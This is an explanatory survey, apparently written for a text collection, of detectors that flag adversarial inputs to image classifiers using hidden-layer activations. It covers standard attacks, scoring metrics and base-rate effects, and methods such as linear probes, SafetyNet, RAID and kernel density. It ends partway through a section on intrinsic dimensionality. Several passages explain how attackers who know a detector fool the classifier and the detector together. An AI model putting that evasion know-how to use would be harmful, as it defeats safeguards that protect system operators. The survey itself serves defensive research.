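# Adversarial Example Detectors Built on Hidden-Layer Activations and How They Perform on Unseen Attacks

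## Adversarial examples, hidden activations and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Researchers have studied image classifiers most, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. An adversarial example detector labels each input as adversarial or clean (not altered to mislead the model), so that the system around the model can refuse a suspect input or ask a human to look at it. One large family of detectors uses the network's hidden activations, the values it computes between input and output, because an attack can leave traces there even when the image looks normal. These detectors often do well on the attack their designers used to build them, and worse on others.

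### From pixels to activations

A classifier receives an image as a vector, or list of numbers. Research on these detectors often uses two small data sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual harder test.

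The classifier passes this vector through a series of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the i-th layer as

Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

Here Aⁱ is a matrix of weights and bⁱ a vector of offsets, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer forms many weighted sums of the previous layer's output and passes on the positive ones. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit for this input, and a layer's activations form a vector. The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

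Weighted sums also explain how a tiny change can do so much damage. Suppose every pixel in a sum over n pixel values shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that the sum then grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

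### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers commonly use three distances to measure how slightly an image has been altered. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the L0 distance as the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change.

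The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances can differ widely for the same change to an image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1. The L-infinity distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is 2.8 and the L0 distance is 784. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. Carlini and Wagner don't argue that any one norm is best, and they note that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

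An attack's perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change it may make in a stated norm, and its value depends on the pixel scale. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many programs first divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. Papers use both scales, sometimes on the same page. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attack MNIST with ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale and CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Since 8/255 is about 0.031, the MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. A person can still read an MNIST digit after such a large change because almost all its pixels are either ink or blank paper. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale can turn any image into uniform grey.

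Preprocessing can put pixel values on other scales. Goodfellow and colleagues fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007, which is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On the 0 to 1 scale, the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. L2 distances also depend on the scale, so a distance of 2 on the 0 to 1 scale is 510 on the 0 to 255 scale.

### The attacks

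Two of the standard attack methods work inside a fixed budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss that training minimizes. It is high when the network, with weights θ, gives the true label y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ is positive at pixels where a small increase in value would raise the loss, and negative where it would lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known example, in which GoogLeNet correctly labels an image as a panda before the step and labels it as a gibbon afterwards.

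Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which moves the result back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the original image. Under the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. In training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2, which could move a pixel 14 units, but projection kept it within 8 of its original value. They start the search from a random point inside the region, while the closely related basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original image.

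The choice of attack method matters even when the perturbation budget is the same. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and then attacked it at ε = 8. The network correctly classified 87.3% of the clean test images, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD.

Other attacks search for a small change just large enough to fool the classifier. DeepFool, introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), ranks pixels by how strongly they push the network towards a chosen wrong class. It then changes the top-ranked pixels, two at a time in the version for digits, up to a cap on the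 number of pixels.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where δ is the change to the image and f falls to zero or below once the wrong class has the highest score. A search finds a small constant c for which the attack still succeeds, and Carlini and Wagner give versions for all three norms. A confidence setting, κ, makes the attack continue past the decision boundary until the wrong class leads by a margin, which requires a larger change to the image.

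DeepFool and CW have no fixed budget, so the size of their changes varies from image to image, and it is often much smaller than FGSM's. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM the smallest ε that fooled a network on 90% of the data, its average change was about five times DeepFool's, and more than ten times on ImageNet. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) uses ε = 8 for PGD and BIM in its tests, but DeepFool has no explicit setting for size. So when PGD and DeepFool are compared, the size of the change nearly always differs as well as the method.

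### Scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a score for each input, higher for more suspicious ones, and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The TPR depends on which inputs count as adversarial. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, count only attacks that fool the classifier. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, likewise discard failed attempts before scoring. A test that keeps failed attempts instead measures how well the detector detects any tampering, whether or not it fools the classifier.

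Designers can choose a threshold without any adversarial examples. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, computes the score on held-out clean images and sets the threshold so that only 2% of them score above it. This keeps the FPR near 2% as long as later clean inputs resemble the held-out ones, but the TPR still depends on the attack.

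The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Other papers report accuracy on a balanced test set, half clean and half adversarial. This accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so chance is again 0.5. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) also train their detector on a balanced set, with one adversarial copy of each clean image.

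That average can hide large differences between detectors. A detector that flags 20% of adversarial inputs and no clean ones has an accuracy of 60%, and so does one that flags 90% of adversarial inputs and 70% of clean ones. The first could be useful as an alarm, but the second rarely would be. Carlini and Wagner use the same 60% figure to argue that accuracy alone is not enough, and they ask researchers to report at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%. AUROC has a milder form of this weakness because it averages the TPR over every possible FPR, including rates too high for any operator to accept.

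### Base rates

Adversarial inputs are presumably far rarer in practice than in a balanced test set, where they make up half the inputs. On a balanced set, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has an accuracy of 95%, and 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 1,000 of a million inputs are adversarial, the same detector flags 950 of them and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so about 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms are correct.

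The share of alarms that are right is the detector's precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detectors of AI-generated images, gives the general formula, with π for the share of inputs that are positive:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

When π is small, the share of alarms that are correct depends mainly on the FPR. At π = 1 in 1,000, the detector in the example would need an FPR of about 0.095%, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate, for half of its alarms to be correct. Raising its TPR to 100% would barely increase the share of correct alarms.

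Measured results match the formula's predictions. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that a single detector had a precision of 0.91 on data where 82% of items were positive, but 0.183 where 10.5% were. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for a detector of hijacked AI agents. Yet at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, its precision would be 0.004.

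The base rate of adversarial inputs is generally unknown, and an attacker can change it at will. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends computing precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also notes that the acceptable precision depends on what happens after an alarm. More false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. AUROC, TPR and FPR do not depend on the base rate, so they are convenient for comparing detectors but poor guides to how a detector would perform in use.

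### Three ways an attack can change

Each of these scores is measured on a particular set of adversarial examples. A detector is supervised if any part of it, even just the last step, was fitted on adversarial examples, and clean-only if none was. An attack is seen if its examples were used in the fitting and unseen otherwise. In a cross-attack test, the detector is fitted on one attack and scored on another.

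An attacker can depart from the seen attack by switching methods, such as from FGSM to CW, or by adjusting the same method. Granese and colleagues tested the second case on a toy problem with two clouds of points and a simple classifier, running PGD with two different objectives. The usual objective pushed points across the boundary into the other class, while the second, based on a measure of uncertainty called Gini impurity, pushed them to where the classifier was least sure. A detector trained on the first kind of example dropped from 71% accuracy to 62% when tested on the second, and one trained on the second dropped from 87% to 63% when tested on the first. These drops cannot be attributed to the objective alone, because the two attacks also had different budgets, 1.2 and 5, which Granese and colleagues chose so that each attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 50%.

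An attack's budget can change while its method stays the same. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that its detectors catch almost all attacks of limited L2 size but miss some when the attacker has a large budget. To isolate the effect of the budget, a test has to run one method at several values of ε. Switching from PGD to DeepFool doesn't isolate it, because that changes both the method and the size of the perturbation.

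An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from knowledge of the classifier, whose weights most of the attacks above require. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels: an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows its type and how it was trained but lacks the trained detector itself, and one who knows everything, including its parameters. The last two are detector-aware attackers. An attacker with full knowledge can attack the classifier and the detector at once. Metzen and colleagues do this by replacing the classifier's cost with (1 − σ)·J_cls + σ·J_det, where σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Raising the first term makes the classifier err, and raising the second makes the detector less likely to call the input adversarial.

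One case shows how much this knowledge can matter, because little else changed. Grosse and colleagues had proposed retraining a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence on MNIST and trained it on CW examples. It flagged 98.5% of new CW examples made against the original network. When they ran CW directly against the retrained network, the attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

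The 98.5% score accurately measured performance on a seen attack, where the images are new but the algorithm, its settings and the attacker's ignorance of the detector are the same as in training. A detector that had learned only that FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly ε could score perfectly on FGSM. It might still miss DeepFool, FGSM at half the budget, and an attacker who deliberately varied the step. Another detector with the same perfect score might catch all three. The seen-attack score alone therefore can't show how a detector will perform when the method, the budget or the attacker's knowledge changes.

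## Binary classifiers trained on hidden activations

One way to detect adversarial inputs is to train a second classifier on the main network's activations. The training data must include adversarial examples, so these detectors are supervised. The simplest computes a single weighted sum of one layer's activations, while others are neural networks that take activations from several layers.

### The linear probe

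A linear probe takes the activation vector a of one layer and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

The weight vector w has one entry per unit, and b is a single number. The dot product w·a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The output p is the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 1.5 and 0.5, and training has produced weights of 2 and −1 and b = −1. Then w·a + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p ≈ 0.82, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the input.

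The label t is 1 for adversarial training inputs and 0 for clean ones. Logistic regression finds the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, −[t·log p + (1 − t)·log(1 − p)], averaged over these inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits probes to language models in the same way, and treats w as a direction in activation space along which the two groups separate. A cruder method uses the direction from the average activation of one group to the average of the other. Unlike logistic regression, it ignores how the individual examples are spread out.

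A linear probe can miss information in a layer that no single weighted sum can extract. A more powerful probe might find it, but its success would then depend partly on the probe itself. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a long-running disagreement over which kind to prefer. Someone building a detector mainly wants it to work, so they can choose the more powerful classifier, though it can also more easily learn quirks of the training attack.

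### A detector network on a frozen classifier

Metzen and colleagues used a small convolutional network instead of the linear probe. A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters at every position in an image, producing a grid of activations, or feature map, for each filter. A convolutional detector can detect the same local pattern anywhere in those maps.

For CIFAR-10, they trained a 32-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on 45,000 images. They used another 5,000 to choose the best version, which labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They then froze the classifier's weights and used an attack to make one adversarial copy of each training image, giving 90,000 inputs in all. They attached the detector to a hidden layer and trained it with cross-entropy for 20 passes through the data. The layer's output still passed through the rest of the classifier, so adding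 the detector did not change the classifier's labels.

They repeated this for FGSM and for the L2 and L-infinity versions of BIM and DeepFool. The perturbation budgets for FGSM and BIM ranged from 1 to 4 in the L-infinity norm and from 20 to 80 in the L2 norm, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. People could not see any of these changes.

Each detector was then tested on new images altered by the attack it was trained on. Detection accuracy on the balanced test set was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. Among attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy by similar amounts, FGSM was generally the easiest to detect and DeepFool the hardest. These scores include adversarial images that failed to fool the classifier.

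An accuracy of 80% shows that the activations contain information about the attack, but a detector with that accuracy would raise too many false alarms to be usable. If it misclassified 20% of both clean and adversarial inputs, and one input in a thousand were adversarial, only about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

### Where to attach the detector

Metzen and colleagues also compared several attachment points for the detector, numbered from the input towards the output. For each attack with a budget, they used the smallest ε that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Position 2, at a middle layer, worked best for FGSM and BIM. The features there are already fairly abstract, but the feature maps still have their full resolution. The much deeper position 4 worked best for both versions of DeepFool.

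The main CIFAR-10 results are for detectors placed at whichever position worked better against each attack, so both the placement and the training data depended on knowing the attack. A designer who did not know which attack to expect would have to choose one position or run detectors at both.

The second experiment used VGG16, an older convolutional network, on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 10,000 training images but only 500 test images. When attached after the fourth pooling layer (a layer that shrinks the feature maps), the detector was at least 85% accurate for nearly every combination of attack and budget. The exception was the L2 version of BIM with ε = 400, where the detector did no better than chance.

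An L2 budget of 400, spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values of a VGG16 input, changes each value by only about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack was still detectable, since a detector trained with a larger budget recognised these same examples with 78% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues concluded that the detector trained with the smaller budget had got stuck during training. A detector can therefore fail on an attack it was trained on because its training went wrong, even when the activations still contain a trace of the attack.

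### Making the detector hard to attack

An attacker who knows a neural network detector can use its gradient along with the classifier's to try to fool both. Metzen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attack that combines the two goals, where σ is the weight given to fooling the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a perturbation limit of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance while the classifier's stayed below 30%. They then trained a new detector on newly generated attacks of this kind, with σ drawn at random each time. Its accuracy was above 70% at every value of σ they tested.

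Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, tried instead to deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. Their detector takes the output of a late ReLU layer and compares each activation with a threshold, which turns the layer into a code of ons and offs. A finer version uses four levels per unit. They expected adversarial inputs to switch on unusual combinations of late units, even when each individual activation looked ordinary. A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel then scores the code c:

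f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Each cᵢ is the code of a training example, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its group, and αᵢ is a learned weight. The width σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. For on-off codes, the squared distance is the number of units that differ. With σ = 1, a stored code that differs in ten units has its weight multiplied by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, so the score depends almost entirely on the nearest stored codes. A small change to the image usually leaves the code unchanged, so the attacker gets little useful information from the gradient.

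Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and on VGG19 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On attacks seen in training, it performed about as well as the detector network of Metzen and colleagues, even though its codes discard most of the detail in the activations. DeepFool was again a strong attack, but it was easier to detect when it had to push the true class out of the classifier's top five guesses, which takes a larger change to the image.

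Lu and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the detector together. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that fooled the classifier and evaded the detector, so lower is better.

| Attack on both at once | SafetyNet, four-level codes | Detector network |
|---|---|---|
| L0 attack | 19.7% | 20.7% |
| L2 attack | 18.7% | 12.3% |
| FGSM | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 96.2% |

SafetyNet did much better than the detector network against DeepFool, but worse against FGSM and the L2 attack. On ImageNet it did better against every attack tried. An extra rule, which rejects any input whose second most likely class has more than a quarter of the top class's probability, cut the 22.0% to 8.3%, but it also rejects about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images. These results cover only attacks that search by gradient, which SafetyNet was designed to obstruct. They don't measure how many undetected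 adversarial examples an attacker could find by searching in some other way.

### Summary statistics of each layer

A detector can also work on a summary of a layer's activations. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, began by applying principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, to the activations of the first fully connected layer of a VGG network. Adversarial examples varied less than normal images along the first 500 to 700 directions, but some lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean along the last 1,000 to 1,500, where normal images hardly vary.

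A classifier using those last directions separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy on the attack it was trained on, but Li and Li abandoned it. The last directions have almost no effect on the network's label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the attack's trace from them and still fool the network.

The final detector uses the convolutional layers. For each filter, it treats the activations at all positions in the image as a sample and records the minimum, the maximum and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. It also records the average size of the activations along each principal direction. The minima, maxima and percentiles have the further advantage of having no smooth gradient for an attacker to follow.

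A cascade of linear support vector machines, which separate two groups with a flat boundary, then classifies the images layer by layer. The first stage uses statistics from the first convolutional layer to clear images that seem clearly normal. It passes the rest to the next stage, which adds the next layer's statistics. An image counts as adversarial only if no stage clears it, so each stage has to pass on nearly all adversarial images. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, Li and Li set each stage to keep 97% of them. Five such stages keep 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The false positive rates also multiply, which is the benefit of the design. If each of the five stages passed on half of the remaining clean images, the cascade would flag only about 3% of all clean images.

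Li and Li trained the cascade on 45,000 normal images from ImageNet and 2,000 adversarial ones. They made the adversarial images with an early attack that uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, to search for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. On 5,000 new normal images and 2,000 new adversarial images from the same attack, the cascade was 83.4% accurate on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG16. A detector that labelled every image normal would have scored 71.4%. The AUROC on AlexNet was 0.907, which is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the ratio of normal to adversarial images.

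For classifiers trained on a single layer, accuracy on AlexNet rose steadily from 57.5% at the earliest layer tested to 79.0% at the last. On VGG16, accuracy instead peaked at 84.1% near the input and stayed between 71% and 75% in the later layers.

### Combining several layers

If the best layer varies, a detection system can monitor several layers at once. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal, 2020) attaches four detectors to an 18-layer ResNet, one after each of its four main blocks. Each detector has the same architecture as the part of the ResNet that follows its attachment point, but ends in two outputs, clean and adversarial. The system flags an input if at least two detectors do.

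The next table gives the true positive rate on CIFAR-10, in percent. Sivamani and colleagues trained each detector separately for each attack and tested it on the same attack.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 89.0 | 69.5 | 65.5 | 72.1 |
| After block 2 | 94.4 | 78.9 | 73.0 | 84.5 |
| After block 3 | 94.0 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| After block 4 | 95.5 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 87.9 |
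| Two or more agree | 97.5 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 94.2 |

The combination beat the best single detector on every attack, by 6.3 percentage points on DeepFool and by 2 to 5 points on the others. The detectors must therefore miss partly different inputs. The false positive rate was at most 0.06% on CIFAR-10 and 0.12% on MNIST, where the combination caught 89.1% to 99.5% of adversarial inputs.

The deepest position was best for every attack in this table, even though the detector there was the smallest. Metzen and colleagues had found a middle layer best for FGSM, but with a different ResNet and much smaller perturbation limits. Sivamani and colleagues used ε = 0.2 for FGSM and PGD, which is 51 on the 0 to 255 scale if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Metzen and colleagues used at most 4 on that scale. The best layer may therefore depend on the network and the perturbation limit.

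*DLA* (Dense-Layer Analysis; Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019) joins the activations of all the fully connected ("dense") layers into one vector. A separate network with six dense layers, called the alarm model, classifies that vector as clean or adversarial. Sperl and colleagues recommend training one alarm model per attack and running them side by side. The operator then decides whether one alarm is enough to flag an input or several models have to agree.

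The reported F1 scores combine precision and TPR as 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR). With each alarm model tested on its own attack, F1 ranged from 0.975 to 0.993 on MNIST and from 0.727 to 0.855 on CIFAR-10. On a balanced test set, a useless detector that flagged every input would score 0.667, not far below the lowest CIFAR-10 score, which was for CW. On average across the experiments, the models flagged 2% of clean MNIST images and missed 1% of adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, they flagged 22% of clean images and missed 16% of adversarial ones.

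Sperl and colleagues ran two further tests to see what the alarm models had learned. In the first, they checked whether the models would flag any disturbance of the pixels by adding random noise to clean images, matching the size of the adversarial changes. F1 fell by at most 10%. In the second, they trained an alarm model to recognise clean images that the classifier had got wrong, and it failed. These results suggest that the models detect something more specific than noise or an ordinary mistake, but they do not show that every attack changes the activations in the same way.

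CW attacks against the classifier and alarm model together succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST, with an average L2 distance 62% larger than for attacks on the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the average distance rose from 0.14 to 5.06.

### Selecting individual units

Most hidden units may be of little use for detection. In *RAID*, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) compute each hidden unit's average activation on clean images and on adversarial copies of the same images. They discard the half of the units whose two averages differ least and choose 64 of the rest at random. They then train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify inputs as clean or adversarial from those 64 activations.

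When Eniser and colleagues trained and tested RAID on the same attack, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for all six attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the results depended much more on the attack. RAID separated PGD and FGSM examples perfectly, but the budget for both was 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used on that data set. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how RAID would do against PGD at a smaller budget. For DeepFool and CW the AUROC was 0.91, and the forest flagged 20% and 24% of clean images.

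Choosing 64 units at random worked about as well as choosing the 64 with the largest differences, and monitoring 256 units was hardly better than monitoring 64. Eniser and colleagues suggest that the units with the largest differences tend to react to the same images, so they add less information than a varied set. The units with the smallest differences did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.5.

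Because many different sets of units work, a defender can train a pool of detectors and pick one at random for each input. Eniser and colleagues did this with 32 forests and lost almost no accuracy. They argue an attacker would find it hard to fool the whole pool, but they did not attack it.

*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) argues for picking a detector at random for each input. If a fixed detector catches 99.9% of adversarial inputs and the attacker has a copy of it, the attacker can make a few thousand examples offline, find the few that escape and send only those. With a randomly picked detector, the attacker can't be certain in advance which examples will escape.

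Fisher and colleagues use detectors called fingerprints, which are even simpler than a trained probe. Each fingerprint is the average activation of a few dozen randomly chosen units in the last layers, which amounts to a weighted sum with equal weights on those units and zero on the rest. For each class, they compare clean images of that class with images of other classes that an attack has pushed into it. They keep a fingerprint if its average differs enough between the two groups, relative to its spread. To test a new image, they draw fingerprints for the class the network predicted and check whether their values fit genuine members of that class better than attacked images. On ImageNet, they report near-perfect detection with few false alarms.

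### Moving a detector to another network

Each of these detectors is specific to the network whose activations it was fitted to. In a linear probe, the fifth weight multiplies the activation of the fifth unit. If the operator replaces the classifier, the new one's fifth unit will probably respond to something else, and the new layer may have a different number of units. Retraining the classifier from a different random initialization can cause the same problem, because independently trained networks don't generally learn the same features in the same units.

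*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) divides the detector into a part specific to one network and a part that can be transferred to other networks. It takes feature maps from four depths of the original classifier and pools each one over all positions, for example by averaging. A small learned layer, the projection, turns each result into a vector of 128 numbers. The four vectors become the nodes of a graph, with stronger links between vectors that point in more similar directions. A graph neural network passes information along these links, and a final small network computes the probability that the input is adversarial. *GraphRectify* trains the projections and the graph part together on clean images and PGD examples.

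To move the detector, they freeze the graph part and train new projections for the new classifier. Matching the length of the vectors is not enough, because the graph part expects the patterns it learned on the old network. GraphRectify therefore runs each image through both networks and corrects each new vector with the help of the old one:

ṽₜ = vₜ + η · tanh(R([vₜ, vₛ]))

The vectors vₜ and vₛ come from the new and old networks at the same stage, and R is a small trained network that takes both as input. The tanh function keeps every number between −1 and 1, and η is 0.1, so no entry of the vector can move by more than 0.1. Only the corrected vectors go into the frozen graph part.

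Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested moving a detector between an 18-layer and a 34-layer ResNet in both directions, and from the 18-layer ResNet to MobileNetV2, a compact network with a different design. They used three image data sets and four attacks, each aimed at both the classifier and the detector. The average AUROC was 0.877 for GraphRectify and 0.840 for a detector of the same design trained from scratch on the new network.

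Without adaptation, the old detector had an AUROC of 0.299 on the new network. This is worse than chance, since an AUROC below 0.5 means that clean inputs tended to get higher scores than adversarial ones. A poor score is unsurprising for MobileNetV2, because the test had to use untrained projections wherever the layer sizes did not match. But the AUROC was also below 0.5 between the two ResNets, at 0.444 in one direction and 0.311 in the other.

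The benefit depended on how much data was available for the new network. With 1% of the training data, starting from scratch was better, scoring 0.789 against GraphRectify's 0.764. From 5% upwards, GraphRectify was better on average. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, it needed 25% of the data to do better. The largest gain among the three moves was to MobileNetV2, from 0.781 to 0.850.

The improvement also depended on keeping the old network. Removing the correction step, or replacing the old network's vectors with zeros, lowered the AUROC to 0.819, below that of a detector trained from scratch, so the reused graph part was no advantage by itself. None of the comparison detectors was trained from scratch with access to both networks, so some of the gain may come simply from having a second network's activations for the same image. In use, GraphRectify needs an extra full pass through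 the old classifier for every input.

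## Detectors based on distance, density and clusters in activation space

A detector can also measure how unusual a new input's activations are compared with those of clean images. A network trained to classify images tends to produce similar late-layer activations for images of the same class. An attack that changes a label from "cat" to "dog" has to move the image's activations towards those of dogs. If it moves them only far enough to change the label, they may end up in a region that contains few activations from real dog images.

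Detectors based on kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality, the Mahalanobis distance, and nearest neighbours combined with influence functions all compare an input with clean training images. In their usual tests, however, all four use a final classifier trained on adversarial examples, which makes them supervised detectors.

### Kernel density

Most random settings of an image's pixels look like noise, so natural images fill only a thin region, called a manifold, of the space of all possible images. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assume that an attack pushes an image off this manifold, because the change means nothing to a person. They expect the image to move towards the manifold of the wrong class without reaching it.

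To measure this, they estimate how densely clean training images surround the input in the last hidden layer:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the activation vector of the input, and the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the class that the network predicted. A training image at distance σ adds e⁻¹, or about 0.37, to the sum, while one at distance 3σ adds e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. The density is therefore high only if several training images lie within a few σ of the input, and a low density suggests an adversarial input. If the bandwidth σ is too small, the estimate has gaps between the training images, and new clean images can fall into them. If σ is too large, the estimate smooths out the differences that the detector needs.

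Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of a BIM attack. The density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. On CIFAR-10, 92.4% of CW examples had a lower density than their original images, but only 70.1% of FGSM examples did.

Density works poorly when the attacked image lands very close to the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore added an uncertainty measure based on dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random. They left dropout on while running each image through the network 50 times, and measured how much the outputs varied. The two measures can disagree. When BIM continued well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the examples had a lower density than the originals, but only 4.0% had a higher uncertainty.

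A logistic regression combines the two measures. Its AUROC over all attacks was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers. The non-adversarial group in these tests included images with random noise of the same size as the attack, so a detector could not score well by flagging every altered image. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.722 for FGSM to 0.954 for BIM run past the decision boundary.

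### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can distinguish two points whose surroundings are equally dense but arranged differently. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density, but the LID estimate is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

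Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, the dimension of a flat surface. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, which gives 3. LID applies the same calculation to data, replacing area or volume with the share of data points within a given distance. If F(r) is that share and F′(r) its rate of growth, the LID at distance r is r·F′(r)/F(r), and the local dimension is the limit as r shrinks to zero.

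In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between an input and its k nearest neighbours, in order of size:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

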